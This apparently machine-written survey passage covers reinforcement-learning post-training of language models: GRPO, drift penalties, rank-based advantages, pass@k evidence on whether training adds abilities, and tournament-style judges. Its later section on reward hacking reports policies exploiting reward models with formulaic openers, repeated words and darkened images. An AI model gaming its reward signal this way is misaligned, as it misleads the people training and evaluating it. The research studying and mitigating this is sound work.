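Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed what happens when training also penalises drift from a reference policy. In this analysis, each update finds the best policy given the current advantages and the penalty. The result is the reference policy reweighted by exp(A/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, so gains don't simply accumulate from step to step. If p is the current success rate on a prompt, the next one satisfies

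new log-odds = reference log-odds + 1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))

(Mroueh adds a small constant inside the root to prevent division by zero.) The last term is always positive, so the success rate is above the reference policy's after every update. If the rate settles, it must also settle above the reference. For example, with β = 5 and a reference success rate of 20%, the rate jumps to 29% and then settles at 28%. With the same β and a reference rate of 0.1%, the rate in Mroueh's calculation keeps oscillating instead of settling.

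Mroueh also trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, and its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The theory predicted an increase, but a much larger one. The experiment used β = 0.1, which makes the last term at least 20, so the formula predicts near-certain success even on a prompt that starts at 2%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The theory also lets each prompt's success rate change freely, whereas a real policy has to apply what it learns to test questions it never trained on.

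When the term for ranks replaces GRPO's, the penalty makes the log-odds of a useless feature settle at the reference value plus (4w − 2)/β. A feature that starts at 10% and wins 60% of comparisons (w = 0.6) ends at 14% with β = 1, but at 86% with β = 0.1. A strong penalty can therefore keep the effect of a mild bias small, but it also limits useful behaviour by the same formula.

### Behaviours that the policy never samples

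Training can reinforce only behaviours that appear in the sampled responses, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor leaves it at zero. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group must also contain both right and wrong responses. If each response is right with probability p, a group of G responses is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For eight responses, this is 57% at p = 0.1 but only 8% at p = 0.01. Increasing the group size to 64 raises the second figure to 47%.

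If each response has a probability p = 0.01 of showing the behaviour, 92% of groups of eight contain no example of it. A judge that ranks every group still supplies some contrast between the responses in these groups, but this can only reinforce something else.

General habits are easier to find than solutions to particular problems. A batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each contains 1,024 responses. A habit that appears in one response in a thousand, whatever the prompt, turns up about once per batch. If the correct solution to one hard problem is equally rare, fewer than 1% of the groups for that problem will contain it.

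In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how likely a behaviour must be initially for training to make it more common. They rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation and measured how often the models produced it before and after training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
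| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest model learned nothing. After the researchers fine-tuned the two smallest models to produce the quotation 14% and 8% of the time, the same training raised those rates to 98.7% and 92.5%.

Partial credit can help when a model rarely succeeds at first, because responses that all fail can still earn different rewards if some get further than others. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for how closely its text matched the quotation, it reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10.2%, while credit for reaching any of five key steps raised it to 92.2%. This second result shows what an accurate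 graded reward can do, but it comes from one problem with a reward built around its known solution, and such rewards are hard to obtain for most tasks.

Even partial credit didn't produce a complete success when the model had none to start with. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model to suppress the correct answer. Its average partial reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right final answer.

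### Rare correct answers

A policy may solve a problem in several ways, some much less likely than others. The idealised update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, however rare the response is, but actual GRPO training does not seem to do this.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They measured success by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem with success rate p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The model trained with GRPO scored higher than the original for up to about 16 attempts, but lower with hundreds of attempts.

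Better results with many attempts have to come from rare solutions. Suppose training raises every success rate by a fifth. On a problem with p = 1/2, pass@1 rises from 50% to 60%, but pass@512 can hardly rise because it is already almost 100%. On a problem with p = 1/512, pass@1 barely changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

The researchers sorted the correct proofs for each of 800 problems by their probability under the original model. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs, but almost never that of the least likely. They call this *rank bias*, where "rank" refers to a proof's probability, not its reward.

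He and colleagues suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely proofs, because nothing in GRPO's objective favours them. A simple calculation supports this. If every response had its own adjustable weight, the expected gradient for a response would be its probability times its advantage, so a correct response that is ten times as likely would have ten times the expected gradient. With only two possible outcomes and a constant difference in advantage, raising the better outcome's probability from 1% to 10% would take 3.6 times as long as raising it from 10% to 90%. In the idealised update, it takes about half as long. Language models share weights between responses, so they probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

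As a remedy, He and colleagues propose an *unlikeliness reward*, which reduces the reward for correct proofs by up to a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most likely ones, and leaves wrong proofs at zero. They also tried two passes over each batch. GRPO's clipping rule stops changing the probability of likely proofs once it has moved far enough, so the second pass mainly affects the others. The table shows how many of 9,600 training problems each method solved during one run through the data, with 32 attempts per problem.

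| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward, two passes | 8,065 |

The last three methods also used a drift penalty five times as strong as ordinary GRPO's. In a separate run, the stronger penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but gave little improvement over the original model. The unlikeliness reward slightly reduced accuracy with one or two attempts.

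Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate p. Their method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average of log p, which is what supervised learning does when it fits a model to correct answers. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. The gradient of log p is also a sum over all numbers of attempts:

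∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series for log p. MaxRL with G responses per prompt keeps the first G − 1 terms, so larger groups bring the objective closer to log p and also make the update less noisy.

MaxRL changes one line of code, dividing the centred rewards by the group mean instead of the standard deviation. If one of eight answers is right, its advantage is 7 and each wrong answer's is −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. The next table gives the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong answers for groups of eight, counting groups whose answers are all right or all wrong as zeros. Tied answers get the average of their ranks.

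| Success rate | Groups with contrast | Ranks | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 2 | 2.61 | 6.79 |
| 10% | 57% | 2 | 2.33 | 5.22 |
| 50% | 99% | 2 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 57% | 2 | 2.33 | 1.11 |

Tajwar and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. With many attempts, it did better than both GRPO and the original model in seven of the eight cases. In a maze task with a tiny model, MaxRL with 16 responses per prompt did better than GRPO with 128. When the researchers trained for many passes over one small dataset, MaxRL learned more slowly at first but scored higher by the end.

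Weighting rare successes more heavily also amplifies the checker's rare mistakes. In Budianu and Bejar's *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a student project with a half-billion-parameter model, flipping 10% of the rewards at random lowered pass@1 from 51.3% to 29.8%, but pass@32 only from 78.0% to 74.0%. These are single runs, but the mechanism is easy to check. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, a 10% flip rate marks at least one of them right 81% of the time, and if only one is marked right, it gets an advantage of 15.

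### Whether training adds abilities

If training only multiplies probabilities, it might seem unable to teach a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this is roughly what happens, starting a long dispute. They compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after training with right-or-wrong rewards. The trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

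Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. The relative baseline doesn't seem responsible either, because six algorithms, including PPO with its value model, gave similar results. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers did raise the score at every number of attempts, which makes sense because those answers can contain steps that the smaller model would never have sampled.

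The idealised update can't explain the decline in pass@k at large numbers of attempts, because it can only raise the success rate on a prompt, which raises pass@k too. The decline must come from ways in which real training departs from that update, such as rank bias, or changes learned on one problem that hurt performance on another. The evidence is mixed on whether the drift penalty prevents these losses. A strong penalty stopped the decline in He and colleagues' experiments, but a weak one made pass@128 much worse in Yue and colleagues'.

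More recent results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossing for a 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, but the base model solved more problems with 64 attempts. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered pass@32 on grade-school maths when it followed supervised fine-tuning, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint.

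*KARL* (2026) gives evidence that a model gained new abilities from training to search for information over many steps. The trained model's best result from two attempts beat the base model's best from 16, and it solved some prompts that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model lacked an ability. A model that solves a prompt 5% of the time still has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and Yue and colleagues found that base models often overtook trained ones only after more than 16 attempts.

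Pass@k cannot show whether training created an ability or amplified an existing one. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@256 goes from 2.5% to 92%. This looks like a new ability, although the update has only amplified an existing one. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that with pretrained models, it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was absent before training or merely improbable. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes asking whether training expands what a model can reach in practice. The answer depends on how many attempts the model is allowed, so whether a behaviour is new becomes a matter of degree.

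*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when rewards depend only on the final outcome, improving much on the base model can take exponentially many reward checks in the worst case.

Making the parts of a solution more common can still produce a complete solution that the model has almost never written. Suppose a solution needs five choices, and the policy makes each one correctly 10% of the time. The complete solution then appears once in 100,000 responses. If training on other problems raises the rate for each choice to 90%, the complete solution appears in 59% of responses.

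Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a few token choices account for most of the gain in one model. Training had raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top choice of token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% by itself. Raising the probability of tokens the base model already favoured recovered nothing on these problems. "Sharpening" is therefore misleading if it means making the base model more confident in its existing top choices, because training changed the top choice at these few points.

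*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the two sides have studied models in different states. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model two functions separately and found that reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them. Qu ran a similar test with three small models and two operations on strings of digits. After supervised training on each operation alone, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts none solved a held-out problem that combined the two. After GRPO, two of the models still scored zero and the third reached 48%.

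Before GRPO, the third model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes were apparently enough to get learning started. One of the other two models began to learn after Qu showed it 100 worked combinations, which raised its success rate to 6%. GRPO then raised it to 45%. The model's pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so training had enabled it to solve some problems it previously could not solve in 64 attempts.

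## Training experiments that replace scores with ranks

Isolating the effect of ranking requires two training runs that use the same reward model and differ only in how they convert its scores into advantages. Published experiments come close to this design, but most also change something else, such as the size of the updates, the judge, or the information used to rank the responses.

### Faster learning or larger updates

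Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, once with GRPO and once with GOPO. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses each, and both methods used the same reward model. The tasks included summarising online posts and open-ended chat. GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies at the same training step, in random order, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The response that won on most criteria won the comparison.

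The table shows how often GOPO won, averaged over every reported checkpoint and three sampling temperatures, with the lowest and highest individual results.

| Model | Summaries, average | Summaries, range | Chat, average | Chat, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55% | 51–62% | 51% | 47–57% |
| 4B | 53% | 46–60% | 53% | 47–60% |
| 8B | 57% | 52–61% | 53% | 46–59% |

GOPO has a modest advantage on summaries and a small one on chat. Choi and colleagues' confidence intervals for these win rates account for variation from resampling the trained policies' responses, but not from retraining the policies. Still, all six averages are above 50%, which would happen about once in 64 times if the methods were equally good.

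A third task tests whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas or keeping to a length limit. A program checks most of the results, which avoids the risk that style sways the judge. At every sampling temperature, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's best checkpoint with GOPO scored higher than its best with GRPO and came earlier in training.

Choi and colleagues tracked the average reward-model score on held-out prompts and found that GOPO reached GRPO's best score in about half the steps. On summaries, GOPO took 100 steps instead of 200 for the largest model and 250 instead of 500 for the smallest. On chat, the largest model needed 125 of its 200 steps.

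Choi and colleagues also compared these earlier GOPO checkpoints with the final GRPO policies, which had the same reward-model score. GPT-5 preferred GOPO's responses only 50% to 53% of the time. Ranking therefore seems to have helped the policy reach about the same quality earlier in training. If it had also protected the policy from errors in the reward model, GOPO's responses should have been clearly better at an equal score.

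GOPO's larger advantages could have the same effect, because Choi and colleagues report only one learning rate. They used distance from the starting model only to decide how long to train each model size. For each task, they measured how far the smallest model had moved after 500 steps, and stopped training the larger models once GOPO had moved them equally far. They did not compare GOPO and GRPO policies that had moved equally far.

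*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) includes the kind of learning-rate test missing here, but for Rank-GRPO, which trains a model to recommend items and, despite its name, does not use rank-based advantages. Doubling or tripling the learning rate gave better results for the first 750 steps, but neither run reached the ordinary run's target score of 24.19 within 2,000 steps. The doubled rate came close, at 24.12, while the tripled rate never got above 23.20.

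Larger steps can therefore give an early lead that later disappears. GOPO's summarization results with the 4-billion-parameter model fit this pattern. GOPO's win rate averaged 57% over the first three checkpoints and 50% over the last three. With the largest model, the win rate stayed at 57%, but the run may have been too short for a lead to fade. A learning-rate test wouldn't settle the question on its own, because larger advantages also weaken the drift penalty.

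Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, changed the size of the advantages in the opposite direction. Their method, GPRS, replaces each response's score with the fraction of scores in the group, including its own, that it equals or exceeds. It then subtracts the mean of these fractions but does not divide by their standard deviation. Four responses with different scores get advantages of 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. GOPO would give them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, which are 5.3 times as large.

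Zhu and colleagues compared GPRS with GRPO and with REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose each trained model's responses over those of the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and model | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama3-8B | 51.1% | 52.5% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 65.6% | 57.6% | 66.5% |
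| Dialogue, Llama3-8B | 65.4% | 55.1% | 65.7% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 55.5% | 56.0% | 64.3% |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points in all four rows. But REINFORCE++, which keeps the magnitudes of the scores, came within a point of GPRS in two of them. So good results on these tasks did not always require ranking.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B with reward models of four sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results of GRPO and REINFORCE++ varied a lot with reward model size, while those of GPRS stayed fairly steady. Like Choi and colleagues, they attribute this to the order of reward model scores being more reliable than their magnitude.

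The drift penalty is another possible explanation. Zhu and colleagues used the same penalty weight, 0.05, for every method, but with four responses per prompt, GPRS's advantages are typically 0.28 times as large as GRPO's. This is equivalent to making GRPO's penalty about 3.6 times as strong. A policy that stays closer to its starting point will depend less on which reward model trained it. Running GRPO with a penalty weight of 0.18 would help separate the two explanations.

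GOPO and GPRS both beat GRPO, even though one in effect weakens the drift penalty and the other strengthens it. This is some evidence that ranking itself helps, because neither a weaker nor a stronger penalty can explain both results on its own. However, the penalty changes could still explain both if GRPO's settings were too cautious in one set of experiments and too aggressive in the other.

### The same scores or a better judge

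A pairwise or listwise judge may be better than the reward model it replaces for reasons unrelated to ranking. Two studies let us separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of changing the judge. Each trained once with ordinary scores, once with the order of those same scores, and once with a new judge that compares responses directly.

The first experiment, by Niu and colleagues, uses a method called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). For tasks without a checkable answer, RLRR uses a *pure relative reward*, which equals the win rate when no responses tie.

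The order can come from the scores of an existing reward model (Skywork or URM in these experiments) or from the *Ranking Reward Model*, a language model that Niu and colleagues trained to read several responses together and order them. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write and tested it on WritingBench, where a critic model grades writing in six areas, from law to advertising.

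The second study is Pref-GRPO, in which Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, on 5,000 prompts with eight images each. Their existing reward model, UnifiedReward, scores one image at a time, while the new judge, UnifiedReward-Think, compares two. They tested the results on GenEval, an existing benchmark, and on their own UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts. For UniGenBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether each image contains what its prompt describes. Its verdict matched that of most human annotators in 83% of the 400 cases checked.

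| Training signal | WritingBench, Skywork | WritingBench, URM | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.90 | 70.90 | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores | 72.88 | 73.12 | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Order of the same scores | 73.64 | 74.71 | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| New judge that compares | 81.33 | 81.33 | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Ranking the same scores improved results in all four columns, by 0.70 to 1.59 points. On WritingBench, it helped in every subject area with both reward models. This is the most direct evidence that discarding magnitudes can be useful. The image experiment also avoids the problem of update size, because Wang and colleagues standardise both the scores and the win rates, so the typical advantage is the same size. But the gains are small, and a few repeated runs would show more clearly how much of them is due to chance.

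Changing the judge helped much more than ranking the existing scores. Ranking produced between 9% and 26% of the total improvement gained by moving from the existing scores to a new judge. The rest could come from comparing responses directly, but the new judges also differ from the old ones in other ways.

An important difference is that the Ranking Reward Model, unlike Skywork and URM, was trained on ranked responses from models of various sizes. Niu and colleagues built this data for writing, using 10,000 prompts. A judge trained on such data can learn how a large model's writing differs from a small model's, for example by giving fuller answers and being better organised. The critic model that grades WritingBench may well reward the same features.

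A test without reinforcement learning supports this explanation. Niu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the small Qwen3 model and had each reward model pick the best. The Ranking Reward Model's choices consistently got higher grades than Skywork's, so its judgements were closer to the critic's before any policy training. The test doesn't show whether the closer agreement came from the training data or from reading responses together. Niu and colleagues did not train a pointwise reward model on the same ranked responses, which could answer that question.

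Two other details suggest that reading responses together was not the main cause. The ranker handles only four responses at a time, so the method splits a group of eight into two sets of four and never directly compares 16 of the 28 possible pairs. When Niu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths, average accuracy was 31.3% with GRPO, 31.9% when they ranked an existing reward model's scores and 32.1% with the Ranking Reward Model. That 0.2-point advantage suggests that any general benefit from listwise judging is small, although correctness also influences the ranking in maths, which leaves less for the ranker to decide. The most likely explanation for most of the jump to 81.33 is that the ranker learned from data that suited the benchmark.

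Pref-GRPO's new judge has a different extra advantage because it reasons in writing before it chooses. The largest improvements over score-based training were in rendering text inside images (from 34.4 to 47.1) and in prompts that require logical reasoning (from 32.1 to 44.1). Careful checking should help with both tasks, whether or not the judge sees a second image. Wang and colleagues credit the extra gain to the judge's training on pairs, but their experiments can't separate this from the effect of reasoning.

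Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random to test how well Pref-GRPO tolerates mistakes. UniGenBench accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 from score-based training. This result shows robustness only to random mistakes.

Comparing every pair of images takes longer than scoring each one. Judging time rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight images, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. In the larger groups, the number of requests rose proportionally more, from 64 to 480 per step, but many of them ran in parallel.

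### Correctness and length in the ranking

In maths, where a program can already check the answers, ranking provides a signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong. In one of Niu and colleagues' GRPO runs, the share of groups with both right and wrong answers fell from about 60% to 40% as the policy improved.

RLRR puts correct answers first and sorts them by length, in bands of 2,048 tokens, before the Ranking Reward Model determines the remaining order. The hybrid relative reward adds a small bonus for rank to the checker's correctness score, while the pure relative reward uses only the rank. Both versions clip the advantages so that training doesn't discourage correct answers that rank low.

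Niu and colleagues trained two models this way. The table also includes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Model and method | Maths accuracy | Logic puzzle accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 6,943 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 9,536 |
| 1.5B, pure relative reward | 55.5% | 18.8% | 6,727 |
| 1.5B, hybrid relative reward | 55.4% | 24.8% | 6,484 |
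| 8B, GRPO | 62.9% | 54.3% | 6,567 |
| 8B, DAPO | 64.2% | 63.3% | 5,871 |
| 8B, pure relative reward | 64.1% | 61.9% | 5,287 |
| 8B, hybrid relative reward | 65.9% | 64.8% | 5,025 |

The hybrid reward beat GRPO on both kinds of problem and produced shorter answers. The pure reward also beat GRPO, but with the larger model it did no better than DAPO, which uses no ranking.

In a plain-language summary for the machine-learning conference ICML, Niu and colleagues explain that their method uses judgments of which answer is better instead of how good each answer is. Their ablations suggest that these judgments matter little in maths. When they removed correctness from the ordering, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 47.1% to 45.7%, about the same as GRPO's 45.8%. Most of the gain over GRPO remained when they replaced the learned order with a random one. Removing the preference for short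 answers left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.2%, and made answers 5% longer.

Using larger groups of responses can provide much of the improvement that the ranker adds. The next table shows the smaller model's average maths accuracy in a separate set of runs.

| Responses per prompt | GRPO | RLRR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 55.3% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 55.4% |

With 16 responses, groups are less often all right or all wrong, and the advantage of RLRR disappears. GRPO with 16 responses does about as well as RLRR with eight. The ranker can still be worth using, because sampling twice as many responses takes a lot of compute. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps take 72.8 GPU hours with the checker alone and 79.1 with the ranker, an increase of 9%.

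In another experiment, they replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline, 0.5 for GRPO and 1 for RLRR. Both methods became less stable and clearly less accurate, especially late in training. With a baseline of 1 and the hybrid reward, a right answer's advantage before clipping is between 0 and 0.1, while a wrong answer's is between −1 and −0.9. The policy then learns mostly from its failures, even on prompts it usually gets right. This result supports making rewards relative by subtracting the group mean, which GRPO already does, but it is not evidence for replacing scores with ranks.

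With a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues report almost equal average accuracies for GPRS and GRPO on five maths benchmarks, at 47.4% and 47.0%. This is a little surprising, because GPRS treats ties in a way that changes which prompts matter most. It counts a tie as a win for both responses, so before centring, a right answer always gets 1 and a wrong answer gets the share of the group that is wrong. The gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is therefore the share that is right. If one of eight answers is right, the gap is 0.125, and if seven are right, it is 0.875. A model trained with GPRS therefore learns little from rare successes on hard problems, while one trained with GRPO learns a lot from them.

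The results on the hardest benchmark, a set of 30 competition problems, are slight evidence of this. GPRS solved 16.7% and GRPO solved 20.0%, a difference of one problem. Counting ties as half a win would remove the imbalance.

### Whether ranking prevents reward hacking

The dark and oversaturated images in Wang and colleagues' experiments are clear cases of reward hacking. Training with HPSv2, a pointwise reward model, produced the oversaturated images. Image quality began to collapse around step 160, and the generator's UniGenBench score fell from 61.3 before training to 58.8 after. Training with UnifiedReward improved accuracy but produced the dark images.

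When Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, the images darkened much less. They conclude that fitting relative preferences is the main thing that stabilises training. The ablation is good evidence that ranking has some effect, because it kept the same reward model and the same typical size of advantages. But the evidence for reduced darkening is mostly visual. The two training methods hardly differed on three measures of image quality not used in training: 22.88 and 22.91 on PickScore, 1.38 and 1.39 on ImageReward, and 6.31 and 6.35 on an aesthetic score.

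Ranking can slow this drift but not stop it, because a darker image with a higher score still gets a higher advantage. With eight images, the best one always gets a standardised win rate of 1.53, whereas a standardised score can be as high as 2.65. Ranking therefore helps most when the reward model occasionally gives a bad response an extreme score, and less when it consistently gives slightly higher scores to responses with a bad feature.

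Zhu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in language models. Training with GRPO and REINFORCE++ greatly raised the reward model's scores, but the models' responses grew very long and often repetitive. In one example, a GRPO-trained model was asked for the best time to visit Hawaii and described how shops process credit cards. With GPRS, response length stayed stable. But GPRS's smaller advantages may also explain this, because they make the drift penalty relatively stronger, which discourages strange responses.

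They also prove that GPRS keeps improving the policy, in the sense that responses after an update beat those from before it at least half the time. The proof assumes very large groups and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. A response "beats" another here if the reward model gives it a higher score, so a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model also satisfies the theorem.

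Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, show how far reward hacking can go when training uses only group-relative advantages. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for clinical counselling and, separately, for creative writing. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and subtracted the group mean from each score, without dividing by the standard deviation. Both reward models were Bradley-Terry models, and separate benchmarks measured actual quality.

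The reward model's scores rose throughout training, but the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. The counselling score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 after 200 steps, and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8. The counselling score fell most on the part of the benchmark that measures whether replies are natural and not formulaic.

The policy had picked up habits that the reward models favoured. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also spread to the policy's written reasoning, which the reward models never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

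A weak preference is enough to cause such a change. If responses with a certain habit win 59% of comparisons, the idealised update for rank-based advantages, with a step size of 0.1, raises their share from 0.1% to 60% in 200 steps. This is only an illustration, because Baldo and colleagues used centred scores instead of ranks.

Subtracting the group mean does not remove a habit that has already spread. When all 16 stories contain "galactic", the word's effect on the score is part of the shared error and cancels, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. If one story omits the word and the reward model ranks that story lower as a result, the update pushes the policy back towards the habit.

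The remedy that Baldo and colleagues propose, Dynalize, adds outside information about which habits are undesirable. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent responses, labelled by whether their advantages were positive or negative. It looks for bad habits among the responses that training is reinforcing and can describe one new habit to penalise. A judge model then checks every response for all the habits on the current list, and the reward becomes

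reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits

With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, while the writing score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Both final scores were higher than the best scores from training on the reward model alone.

Subtracting the group mean also affects the penalties, so they work only while some responses in a group avoid the habit. If all 16 responses get the same deduction of 0.5, the mean also falls by 0.5 and the deduction cancels. It is therefore important to find habits early, which Dynalize does by checking for new ones throughout training.

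Baldo and colleagues tested two other possible remedies in the counselling task. In the first, the policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could detect repetition across them. The reward still rose while the benchmark score peaked and then fell.

In the second, they retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred response had none of the habits Dynalize had found, and the rejected one had at least one. The retrained model was about as accurate as before on test pairs (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and training with it led to the same rise and fall in the benchmark score. Most of the habits Dynalize found with the new reward model differed from the earlier ones.

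## Training with a judge that sees the answers together

Niu et al. and Wang et al. gained most from switching to a judge that compares responses directly, but their new judges differed from the old ones in other ways. Later experiments come closer to isolating the effect of comparison.

### Scores that bunch together

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains *agents*, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a map search. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer.

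They argue that scoring each trajectory separately works less well as the agent improves. The trajectories become more alike, so their scores fall in a narrow band, perhaps 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random variation in the judge's scoring obscures the real differences. They call this *discriminative collapse*.

As evidence, they took a group of trajectories for one example query and had the judge score each trajectory repeatedly. The scores of a single trajectory varied between repeats about as much as the scores of different trajectories varied within one round. This is worse than it sounds, because the spread within a round already includes the judge's noise:

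observed variance = variance in quality + variance of the noise

Suppose the scores in one round have a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated scores of the same trajectory have a standard deviation of 0.04. Then the differences in quality have a standard deviation of 0.03, and noise makes up 64% of the observed variance.

Judges often give different responses the same score. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two large models score translations one at a time on seven test sets. Depending on the set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest possible score to 28–64% of the translations, and DeepSeek-R1 to 19–47%. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that a 9-billion-parameter model gave both images in a pair the same score 41% of the time on one benchmark and 57% on another.

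As with Pref-GRPO, ranking alone does not fix this, so ArenaRL can help only if comparing the trajectories directly orders them more accurately.

### Five tournament designs

ArenaRL's judge is Qwen3-Max, a large general-purpose model. It reads the user's request and two trajectories, and scores each trajectory against a list of criteria for the reasoning, the tool calls and the final answer. It then scores them again in the opposite order, and the algorithm adds each trajectory's two scores.

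Suppose the judge gives A 8 and B 7 when A comes first, but gives A 6 and B 8 when B comes first. The verdicts conflict, but B wins when the scores are added, 15 to 14. Adding the scores resolves most of the conflicts that would otherwise count as ties.

Judging every pair in this way takes many comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues tried five designs with groups of eight responses. The win rate in the table is how often two judge models preferred the trained agent's output to a strong proprietary model's on 250 travel-planning requests, ignoring ties. Before reinforcement learning, it was 16.4%.

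| Design | How it works | Comparisons for eight | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | Each trajectory meets one fixed reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | Three rounds between trajectories with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | Random draw; two defeats and a trajectory is out | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | Anchor comparisons, then a knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
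| Round robin | Every trajectory meets every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination, the design they chose, runs as follows for eight trajectories.

1. The agent writes one trajectory by always choosing its most likely next token. This is the anchor. It writes the other seven by ordinary random sampling.
2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor. The scores from these 7 comparisons give all eight trajectories a provisional order, from seed 1 to seed 8.
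3. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6 and 4 meets 5. This takes 4 comparisons.
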